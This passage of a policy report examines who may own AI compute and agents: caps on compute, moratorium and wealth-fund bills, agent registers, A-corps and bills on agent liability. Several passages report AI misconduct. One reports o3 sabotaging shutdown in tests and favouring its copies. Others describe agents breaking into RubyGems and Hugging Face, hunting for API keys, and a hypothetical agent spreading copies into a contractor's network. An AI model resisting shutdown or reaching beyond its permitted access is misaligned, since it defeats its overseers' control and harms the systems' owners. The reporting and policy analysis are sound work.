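Percentages become harder to apply when one company owns another. Suppose a fund holds 40% of a parent company, which holds 60% of a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that owns 5,000 H100s. The fund's economic share of the SPV is:

0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or 24%

If the SPV earned $50 million a year and both companies paid out everything they received, the fund would get $12 million.

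The fund's control could be much greater or much smaller than 24%. The parent has a majority in the SPV, so whoever controls the parent can normally decide what happens to the chips. If one family owns the other 60% of the parent, it can outvote the fund. If thousands of small investors own that 60% and vote only half their shares, the fund casts 40 of every 70 votes, or 57%, and controls all 5,000 chips.

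Contracts can change either result. The family might have given the fund a veto over the budget and the choice of tenants. Or the SPV might have leased the chips to a company that decides what they run, in which case neither shareholder has much say until the lease ends.

The table shows how different laws would treat the fund if it were foreign, if its votes matched its shares, and if the SPV were in the relevant industry.

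| Law | Treatment of the fund |
|---|---|
| CFIUS | No fixed percentage, so the answer depends on the fund's power over important matters |
| UK mandatory notification | The fund lacks a majority of the parent, so the SPV's shares do not normally count as its own, but the government could call in the deal |
| US broadcasting | The fund's 40% of a controlling parent is over the 25% limit unless the regulator allows it |
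| US banking | The fund's 40% of a controlling parent is over 25%, so it needs approval, as an American fund would |

A rule that multiplied the percentages and used a 25% threshold would miss the fund, and a beneficial-ownership register might miss it too. The broadcasting and banking laws avoid this by looking at the parent separately, which would also be the better method for compute.

The current rule on American investment abroad adds direct and indirect votes together to determine whether an American controls a foreign company, according to the text on CustomsMobile. If an American fund had the 24% indirect stake in a foreign SPV and also bought 27% directly, it would have 51% and would count as the SPV's parent. The rule does not add votes to board seats, so a fund with 40% of the votes and 40% of the board seats would not count as holding 80%.

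### The citizen who builds a cluster

An American with $155 million could buy 5,000 H100s, install them in Texas and run agents on them without passing any of these tests. CFIUS would have no foreign investor to review, and the outbound rule would not apply because the money would be invested in the United States. If the same person wanted to buy a quarter of a small-town bank, regulators would first review their record and finances.

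The Dutch rule applies to domestic investors, but only when they acquire an existing data centre. Britain's rule is broader, because the government can call in a British buyer's purchase of assets, including equipment, for review. But nobody has to report such a purchase, so the government would have to find out about it some other way, and it would also have to identify a risk to national security.

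A test for people who build their own clusters would have to apply to operating the machines, as a reactor licence does. The law could require owners to get approval before switching on a cluster above a certain size, and new owners to get it before taking control. To prevent refusals for political reasons, Congress would have to list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a fraud conviction, unexplained funds or inadequate security.

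## Limits on size and public ownership stakes

An owner with a clean record, good security staff and no foreign investors would pass the tests in the previous section and could buy as many chips as it could afford. A government that fears one owner having too much power has to limit how much compute anyone may hold, or take a share of it for the public.

### Caps on one owner's compute

A cap can be a fixed amount of compute or a share of the country's total. If American companies own 15 million H100-equivalents in total, a fixed cap of 3 million and a share cap of 20% allow the same amount, but the share cap allows more as the total grows. The table assumes, as before, that one H100 supports ten agents.

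| | Fixed cap of 3 million | Share cap of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One owner's limit when the total is 15 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| One owner's limit when the total is 30 million | 3 million, or 10% | 6 million, or 20% |
| Largest agent workforce after the doubling | 30 million | 60 million |
| Fewest owners who could hold the whole 30 million | 10 | 5 |

If total compute doubled, a company with 2 million H100-equivalents that kept pace with everyone else would have 4 million. It would break the fixed cap even though its share had not changed. A fixed cap therefore suits people who worry about what one enormous workforce could do. Those who worry about one owner dominating the rest would be better served by a cap on share.

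A share cap is harder to apply, partly because an owner's purchases add to the total. If the total is *T*, the owner has *x* and the cap is *s*, the most the owner can add is:

(*sT* − *x*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

A company that owned 2.5 million of 15 million chips could buy 625,000 more before reaching a 20% cap. It could also exceed the cap without buying any, if a rival went bankrupt and the rival's chips went abroad. A fair rule would probably stop such a company from adding chips but not make it sell any.

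Google would already exceed a 20% cap on any one company's share of the compute owned by American companies. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, its share at the end of 2025 was between 26% and 35%, depending on how many of the smaller owners are American. OpenAI would be far below the cap because it rents its compute. To restrain both companies, a government would have to count each chip towards both its owner's limit and its main user's.

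Since 1994, American law has generally barred a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. A bank can still pass 10% by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase has. A compute cap modelled on this law would limit mergers but not orders for new chips, which is how companies usually add compute. Bank regulators also know the country's total deposits because every insured bank reports its own, but no agency collects such figures for chips.

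Neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft treaty would have capped one owner's total.

### Separating chips, cloud and models

A government could also stop one company from owning several stages of the AI business. Under a strict rule, Google could keep only one of its chip, cloud and model businesses and would have to sell the other two. Customers would benefit because a cloud company with no models of its own has less reason to cut off a developer.

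Congress tried a similar separation rule for railways in 1906. Some railways owned coal mines and competed with the independent mines whose coal they carried, so the Hepburn Act barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that owning shares in a mining company did not by itself break the rule, which left a large gap that later rulings narrowed. A separation rule for AI would have to cover shareholdings too, such as the investment in OpenAI that Nvidia announced in 2025.

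Separating chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers could make compute more expensive. If a chip costs $100 to make, and a chipmaker and a cloud company each add 50%, the developer pays $225. A company that does everything itself can use the chip at cost. Google can also design its chips around its models, while separate companies would have to arrange this by contract.

Separation also does not limit size. A company that only rented out chips could own half the country's compute, and one of its customers could use most of that compute to run agents.

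### Pauses on building

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including sites already under construction. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The pause would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to, for example, require government approval of AI products before release and let communities reject new sites.

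The bill covers any site that can draw more than 20 MW, enough for about 14,300 H100s at the earlier estimate, if it has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", but it doesn't define the phrase, so the owner of 5,000 H100s on a 7 MW site could not be sure whether the pause applied.

The bill restricts the building of new data centres but does not limit how many one company can own. Google could keep all its data centres and buy other companies' too, while a start-up could not build its first. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out that local limits may let owners of existing sites charge higher rents because they face less new competition. A national pause would probably have a similar but stronger effect.

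The bill's reporting rules could reveal more about who owns compute. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including "all financial vehicles" involved in its operation, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The public might then learn of special-purpose vehicles that now appear only in private loan documents. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, so companies could not easily move planned construction abroad.

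Democrats who support the bill held a press conference on 17 November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats in the next Senate. That is fewer than the 60 votes normally needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto by President Trump, who wants more data centres.

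Local voters have moved faster. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 data centre measures in ten states and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's final count. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts the total at "over 40", which seems slightly too high.

Most of the measures restrict data centers without banning them. The most common kind caps a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 MW, and others impose a pause of perhaps 180 days or require voters to approve large projects. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, voted for outright bans, by 76% and 77%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States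 With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Monterey Park in California had already adopted a permanent ban, with 88% of the vote (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

An owner could comply with a 25 MW cap by building a 24 MW site in each of ten towns. Together, the sites would hold about 171,000 H100s, enough for 1.7 million agents, and the agents do not need the sites to be linked. State law also often protects already approved projects. However, National Law Review advises buyers to look for voter-approval rules tied to ownership transfers, so a few local rules may apply to owners as well as sites.

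### The bill for a public half-share

Sanders introduced a second bill on 18 June 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, large AI companies would pay a tax in stock, and a public fund would end up with half of each company. The companies would have to issue new shares for this purpose. If the public is to hold a fraction *s* of the company, the number of new shares is:

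new shares = existing shares × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

For a half-share, *s* is 0.5 and the company issues one new share for each existing one. A company worth $100 billion with 1 billion shares would then have 2 billion shares. It would lose no cash, but each share would be worth $50 instead of $100, and someone who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%. If a company underpaid the tax, the fund's stake would rise to 60%, so it would have to issue three new shares for every two existing ones.

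The fund would hold half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. A founder with half the votes would be left with a quarter. The fund could block an ordinary resolution and could usually pass one, because some shareholders don't vote. If private shareholders cast 80% of their votes, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%.

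Under the bill's text, a company would also have to give the fund one new share for every share it issued later, including shares for employees, although Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax. The fund would always own half, so whenever new investors put in $10 billion, $5 billion of value would pass from the existing private shareholders to the fund. Because borrowing would not trigger the tax, the bill would encourage AI companies to rely more on debt, which financial regulators already consider a problem.

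The tax applies to corporations and partnerships with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. Companies under common control count as one. The owner of 5,000 H100s would have to earn about $4.57 per chip an hour, all year, to reach $200 million. Someone who owned chips personally rather than through a company would apparently not owe the tax, however much they earned.

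Smaller owners would still have to report large purchases. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, businesses that buy more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities. At $31,000 per chip, that is about 806 H100s. The reports would give the seller and the amount spent but not the chips' location, and they would not cover later transfers below the threshold, so they would not amount to a register of chips.

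### Who would vote the public's shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, vote its shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. The president would nominate its seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to one party. But if one party led both chambers, as Democrats will from January 2027, its leaders would write all seven lists.

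The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

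The bill's wording could make this difficult, because it bars the commission from using its votes in any way that has the effect of coordinating how competing companies behave. If the commission voted to slow down model development at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, the companies could argue that it had coordinated them. If it slowed down only one of them, the other two could take that company's customers.

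### What the $7 trillion would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

The valuation depends heavily on how much of a company counts as AI. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value a 5% stake in six large AI companies at about $800 billion, so a 50% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. But their figure includes all of Google, Meta and Microsoft, while Sanders's tax would apply only to the AI businesses of such companies.

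The payments are less certain than the valuation. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. If dividends came to 1% of the companies' value, each American would get about $200.

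Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing if AI shares collapsed. This is true in that the government would pay nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's market value fell by about $1 trillion within days of the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. A fund that owned half of Nvidia would have lost about $500 billion.

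### Smaller stakes and public data centres

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a public wealth fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. In the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, governments and AI companies would decide where the initial money comes from, and the fund could invest in many kinds of company, including those that only use AI. Such a fund would spread income without giving the public control of any AI company.

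OpenAI later discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to Abdullahi (2026), *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. OpenAI would issue only about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones, and private shareholders would keep 95% of the votes. They would give up far less than under Sanders's bill, which may be part of why the proposal appeals to OpenAI.

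The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wants the public to own data centres instead of shares. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends that public research institutions own and operate every data centre on federal land. The institutions could not use the data centres for weapons research, immigration enforcement or predictive policing, and would have to run them on new renewable energy at all hours, without diesel backup. Each site would report to a federal agency every month.

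This is the institute's fallback if Congress won't ban data centres on federal land altogether. According to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), several Democrats have proposed such a ban, partly because the Trump administration could use federal land to get around local opposition.

Public data centres would give researchers an alternative to renting from Google or Amazon, but they would barely reduce private owners' shares of computing capacity. If the government bought 500,000 H100s for $15.5 billion and added them to a national total of 15 million, Google's share would fall from about 33% to 32%. Private companies could also keep building elsewhere.

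### Compensation and separation

Shareholders would challenge Sanders's bill in court. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it required them to hand over. That part was 47% in one year, close to the half-share that Sanders wants. Supporters could answer that Congress has wide powers to tax and that a tax does not become a seizure because it is paid in stock. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes other than income taxes among the states by population, and a tax on owning property can count as direct. This may be why the bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity.

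If the courts required compensation, the government might owe about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year. A cap on future purchases would largely avoid this risk. An owner ordered to sell existing chips would receive the sale price, but few companies could afford a million H100s, and those that could might be near the cap themselves.

The bill's separation requirement could be even harder to carry out. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to leave every other line of business and stop sharing directors or joint ventures with companies outside AI. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after it settled with the government in January 1982. Its local telephone networks were much easier to identify than Google's AI business, because Google uses AI in its search engine and the same chips can run either business.

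The requirement would also still allow one company to own every stage of AI. Chips, data centres and models all count as AI, so Google could move all three into a single new company. That company would lose Google's advertising income but could still favour its own models over those of its cloud customers.

Analysts warned in a Center Square article that companies might also leave the country. The bill partly addresses this by continuing to tax a company that moves abroad if its old shareholders still own most of it or its managers remain mainly in the United States, unless it has substantial business in its new country. But a developer founded in London or Singapore would avoid the tax entirely.

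### A government that owns what it regulates

A fund that receives half of AI companies' dividends gives politicians a reason to keep those companies profitable. If a new safety law reduced the fund's value by 10%, a payout of 5% of the fund would fall by about $100 per person, and voters would notice. The government already has some interest in profits because it taxes them, but few voters connect corporate tax with the money in their bank accounts.

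A similar conflict already exists. Since January 2026, licences to sell certain AI chips to China have required sellers to give the US government part of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) puts at 15–20%. The government therefore earns money only if it approves a sale. It has also acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, without approval from Congress, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven compares this to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

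The bill keeps the commission separate from safety regulators, bans commissioners from owning AI shares, and forbids using the fund to rescue failing companies. These rules mainly prevent personal corruption and would do less to restrain a Congress that wanted to protect its voters' payments.

The bill could also create the concentration of power it is meant to prevent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would set up a new regulatory system for the technology industry. Seven people would hold half the votes in every large AI company in the country, which is more than any billionaire has. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This safeguard might not survive, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of another agency in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020).

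A president can influence these companies even without shares. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors to do so. A president with half the votes and a commission he could dismiss would have had much less need to persuade anyone.

Congress could reduce this danger by dividing the shares among several funds with separate boards, or by taking shares that pay dividends but carry no votes. Non-voting shares would still fund the $1,000 payments if the companies earned enough. But founders would keep control of their companies, and the public would lose the power to say no, which is Sanders's main objection to OpenAI's version.

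## Who may own and run AI agents

The rules in the previous sections restrict chips, sites, investments and companies. A government could also restrict who may own the agents themselves. It would first have to decide what owning an agent means, because several parties may each hold part of one.

### Five parties to one agent

Suppose a freight company uses an agent to book lorries. A developer owns the model's weights, a cloud company owns the chips, and a software firm wrote the agent's instructions. The freight company holds the logins for its accounts with hauliers, and its parent company receives the profits.

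| Party | What it holds | How it could stop the agent | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights | Close the software firm's account | It can't recall weights that it has published for download |
| Cloud company | Chips | Switch off the machines | The same machines may serve other customers, and someone could restart the agent elsewhere |
| Software firm | Instructions | Withdraw the software | The freight company may have its own copy |
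| Freight company | Login credentials | Cancel the credentials | The agent keeps running and may find others |
| Parent company | Profits | Order its subsidiary to stop | It may not know what the agent is doing |

Cancelling an AI agent's credentials is usually the quickest way to cut off its access, but it works only if the agent has no other way in. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a software registry, that independent researchers later linked to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The agents also tried to obtain API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to each other. OpenAI says it is investigating.

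The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to act in an emergency, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026). This would strengthen developers' control over models that customers use through the developer's own service, but would help much less with copies that other people run on their own chips.

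The party that can stop an agent may not be the one that pays for its mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that a major provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a term can't bind a victim who never agreed to it, so a haulier who lost money might still sue the developer. Courts can also hold a company responsible without deciding who owns its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

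A limit on ownership would probably work best if it applied to the operator, the person or company that sets the agent's tasks and gives it its credentials. In the example, that is the freight company. If the limit applied to whoever owned the weights, Anthropic would count as the owner of all its customers' agents and would exceed almost any limit. A limit on whoever received the profits might apply to a pension fund that did not know the agent existed.

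### One agent or thirty thousand

*How to Count AIs* begins with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI officers arrive because the agents have been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then, some of the cheaper agents no longer exist. The original and its copies could count as one agent, because they began with the same weights, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

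This ambiguity would matter to a firm licensed to run 10,000 agents. Suppose it runs 30,000 sessions of one model at a time, which would take 3,000 H100s on the illustrative figures used earlier. It divides the sessions into 300 teams, each with a shared memory. The firm could report one agent by counting the model, 300 by counting teams, or 30,000 by counting sessions. If every session started 100 helpers, the number that Kimi K2.5's developer says the model can direct, the total would be about 3 million. If each of the 30,000 sessions lasted ten minutes, the firm would start 4.3 million sessions a day.

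Agents also change over time. If the firm replaced the model in March, the instructions in June and the memory in September, it would be hard to say when the agents it had licensed in January became new ones.

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links an AI's actions to a responsible person, much as a KYC check links a payment to a customer. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the system that did the harm. The article illustrates the need for thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishment will not deter Betty.

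Some experiments suggest that the boundaries between agents can affect how they behave. In tests the article cites, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told they were the only copy. The article infers that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons, and o3 is now an old model.

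An ownership limit mostly needs thin identification. A regulator who knows that all 30,000 sessions belong to one firm can apply the limit without working out which sessions share goals. The regulator would still need a rule for counting sessions, such as taking the largest number running at once, but the rule could be fairly arbitrary as long as firms found it hard to evade.

### Companies run by agents

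The article's solution to both identification problems is the A-corp, a type of company that people would own and agents would run. A person would form one by registering it and disclosing that they owned it. A sale would take effect only once it was on the public record. The A-corp could hold money, compute and other property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

The owner would give a digital master key to a manager agent. The manager could then issue other agents limited permissions, called tokens, such as one to read network settings or one to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each token against a national register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. The A-corp would be responsible for anything an agent did with its credentials and could not argue that a rogue copy had acted alone.

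Businesses and platforms that dealt with agents would have to check them, and those that failed to might share liability for any harm the agents caused. They would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could get it, as they can get a cardholder's name from a bank. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public, because some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, cannot check beforehand, and others, such as money launderers, would prefer not to.

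The article also predicts that A-corps will solve thick identification without anyone examining the models' goals. Agents need compute to achieve anything, and an A-corp that pays damages has less money for compute. A manager that gives its master key to an agent with different aims risks losing everything. The A-corps that survive are therefore likely to be those whose agents work towards the same goals and respond to fines.

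This prediction comes from economic theory and relies on badly run A-corps failing, but one of them could do catastrophic damage before it failed. An agent that can steal computing power also needs an A-corp's money less, although the article argues that such agents would find it hard to buy compute from legitimate sellers.

The proposal could also leave victims without full compensation, because the article favours limited liability, under which an owner would normally lose only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $50,000 caused $2 million of damage, the victims would recover 2.5% of their losses unless a court made the owner pay the rest. Courts can do this if a company has too little capital or its owner is using it to hide fraud. According to the article, registration and capital costs would probably discourage people from creating a separate A-corp for each risky job, but it doesn't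 propose a minimum amount of capital.

The article suggests that voters might tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. But one person could own thousands of A-corps, so a government worried about concentrated power would have to count all of an owner's A-corps together. The public ownership records would make this fairly easy.

### Companies without human owners

Several US states have passed laws to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. They change little for now, because American law already did not let software own property, but they make it harder for a court or agency to start allowing it.

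Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as company directors or managers. That would probably rule out A-corps in Ohio, even those with human owners.

A ban on legal personality for software doesn't prevent it from controlling a company, which is a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law may already allow this. A founder would set up a limited liability company (LLC) with themselves as the only member (owner). They would adopt an operating agreement that required the company to do whatever a particular program decided, transfer money or chips to the company, and then resign. The program would then control the company's assets without owning them.

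Critics reply that many state laws dissolve an LLC after a set period without members, often 90 days. Bayern answers that some of these laws let the operating agreement override that rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, has argued that courts would reject this reading because legislators never meant to create companies without people. No American court appears to have settled the question. Even if Scherer is right, a founder could try to get around the rule by having two LLCs own each other.

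Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepts that algorithms could control companies and sees this as a reason to ban algorithms from running businesses. According to *How to Count AIs*, he thinks such companies would mostly be useful for crime and might move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. *How to Count AIs* responds that a country could deny these companies access to its markets and compute unless they had identifiable human owners. That could work for the United States, but a small country would have less leverage.

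A company without owners would be a more serious problem for supervision than for the concentration of wealth. If its agents earned enough to pay for their own compute, nobody would receive the profits, and nobody would have an obvious duty to stop the agents. The US beneficial-ownership register would not reveal such a company, because companies formed in the United States no longer have to report to it. A legislature could close the gap by requiring every company to have at least one identifiable human at the end of its chain of owners, and by not letting operating agreements waive this requirement. A founder could still find someone willing to sign whatever the program decided, but that person could at least be sued.

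### What should trigger a licence

Suppose the firm with 30,000 sessions is an insurer. Its agents assess claims, write software and manage investments. It sells insurance policies but none of the agents' work. The table shows how four possible licence triggers, with illustrative thresholds, would apply to the insurer.

| Trigger | Threshold | Would the insurer need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 10,000 at once | Yes if each session counts, no if each of the 300 teams counts |
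| Compute used | 12 million TPP | Yes on the earlier figures, which give 47.5 million TPP |
| Revenue | $200 million a year from agents' work | No, because it sells none |
| Authority | Power to spend $1 million a day, or to control critical systems, without human approval | It depends on what the insurer lets the agents do |

A limit on the number of agents is easy to understand but easy to avoid. The insurer could replace ten sessions with one faster session that did the same ten jobs in turn. The number is also a poor measure of what the agents can do, because an agent that moves millions of dollars counts the same as one that corrects spelling.

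The amount of compute is harder to disguise, but it is only loosely related to the number of agents. Under the earlier ranges for chip speed and agents' activity, 30,000 agents could need anywhere from 286 to 33,000 H100s. At the lower end, the insurer would use only 4.5 million TPP and would not need a licence. It might also own no chips, because its agents ran on Anthropic's models. The law would then have to count the compute that Anthropic used on the insurer's behalf, which Anthropic could estimate from the tokens it billed for.

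Revenue from AI is a poor test of whether a company needs a licence for agents it uses internally. If each of the insurer's 30,000 agents did work worth $10,000 a year, the insurer would gain $300 million of value a year without selling any of that work. A test based on total revenue might require a licence even for a supermarket chain with a dozen agents. The tax in Senator Sanders's share bill has a similar gap, because it depends on receipts from AI businesses.

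Authority is more closely related to the harm agents can do. If 200 of the insurer's agents could each pay claims of up to $5,000 a day, together they could spend $1 million a day, and the insurer would need a licence. An investment firm with only ten agents would need one too if they could trade $1 billion. A regulator could check the permissions in a firm's access records, and tokens like those in the A-corp proposal would make this easier. *How to Count AIs* suggests a lighter version of its rules, limited to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

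However, agents can control more than their formal permissions allow. OpenAI, for example, had not given its agents any authority over Hugging Face's systems. Human approval can also provide little oversight. An employee who had to approve 1,000 payments an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each.

The best trigger therefore depends on the reason for the restriction. The authority given to agents is a suitable trigger for a licence meant to prevent accidents and crime. It works less well for limiting private power, because an owner could use 30,000 agents for research, lobbying and planning without letting any of them spend money. To limit private power, a government would do better to measure the compute an owner uses, including any supplied by other companies.

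### What a register would contain

Proposals for "registering agents" differ in what they would register. The A-corp register would list companies, their owners and their digital keys. Blycha and colleagues would register AI systems as legal objects, rather than persons, and tie each one to one or more identified people. They point out that current technical standards can establish that someone authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it. They list participants outside the framework as a limitation, and the most dangerous agents would probably be among them.

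The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would register the providers of certain consumer agents. Section 401 of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, headed "Foreign agent registration requirement", concerns foreign companies that provide AI systems. The "agent" in that heading is a representative who can receive legal papers, not software.

The insurer might have to add 4.3 million entries a day to a register of individual sessions, which would be unworkable. A register of operators would need only one entry for the insurer, listing its number of sessions, the compute they use and the authority they have. The insurer could update the entry monthly, as long as it reported large changes immediately.

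### Four bills on agents

Four bills introduced in 2026 deal directly with agents. Like the other pending bills, they will lapse in early January unless they become law first.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Whom it covers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Senator Mark Warner | Providers of consumer agents, and large online platforms | Give registered agents access to platforms and set duties towards users |
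| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Operators and developers | Make them liable for hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Operators and developers | Allow lawsuits over hacking by agents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | Organisations that use agents | Have a federal agency write security standards |

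The AI AGENT Act would probably increase the use of agents. Platforms with more than 50 million American users a month would have to let people choose agents to act for them in areas including shopping, social media and personal finance, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. Agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before their agents could use these platforms' interfaces (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The agents would have to follow users' instructions, protect their data, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and a platform could cut off a harmful agent but would have to report this to the FTC.

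The bill is mainly about competition. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way for start-ups to compete with the largest technology companies, so it might reduce concentration a little. But Davis Wright Tremaine finds that it does not decide who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected, the customer, the hotel, the platform and the provider could still argue over who pays. The bill would not cover the insurer's internal agents unless they also acted for consumers on these platforms.

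The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they did not take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop them.

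If the act had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI might have been liable as both the developer and the operator of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills at the time, so it would have struggled to claim that it had no reason to know they could hack. It could still have argued that its precautions were reasonable. Congress has yet to act, but Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

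Crowell & Moring describe the CLAIM Act similarly, as a bill that would let people bring claims against operators and developers over hacking incidents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would instead direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards, guidelines and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Crowell & Moring add that these would include several layers of security, so that one failure would not let an agent loose. NIST's standards are normally voluntary unless another law or a contract makes them compulsory, but a court might use them to judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

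None of the four bills would limit how many agents one person may own or require a licence for a large internal workforce. The insurer could expand from 30,000 agents to 300,000 without anyone's permission, and would face liability only if the agents caused harm.

Liability could still influence who owns agents. Suppose a workforce has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. Google would barely notice the expected cost of $1 million a year, but the liability could ruin a firm that earned $2 million a year and couldn't get insurance. As with export penalties, damages would hardly deter a shell company with few assets. Criminal penalties might deter its managers, if investigators could identify them.

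## Bank accounts, payments and revenue for AI agents

American law does not let software own property, so an agent can only use a bank account that belongs to a person or a company. The bank knows who the owner is and can close the account. Stablecoins give an agent more independence. They are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually at one dollar each. Nobody has to approve a new wallet, and any program that holds a wallet's secret key can spend the tokens in it.

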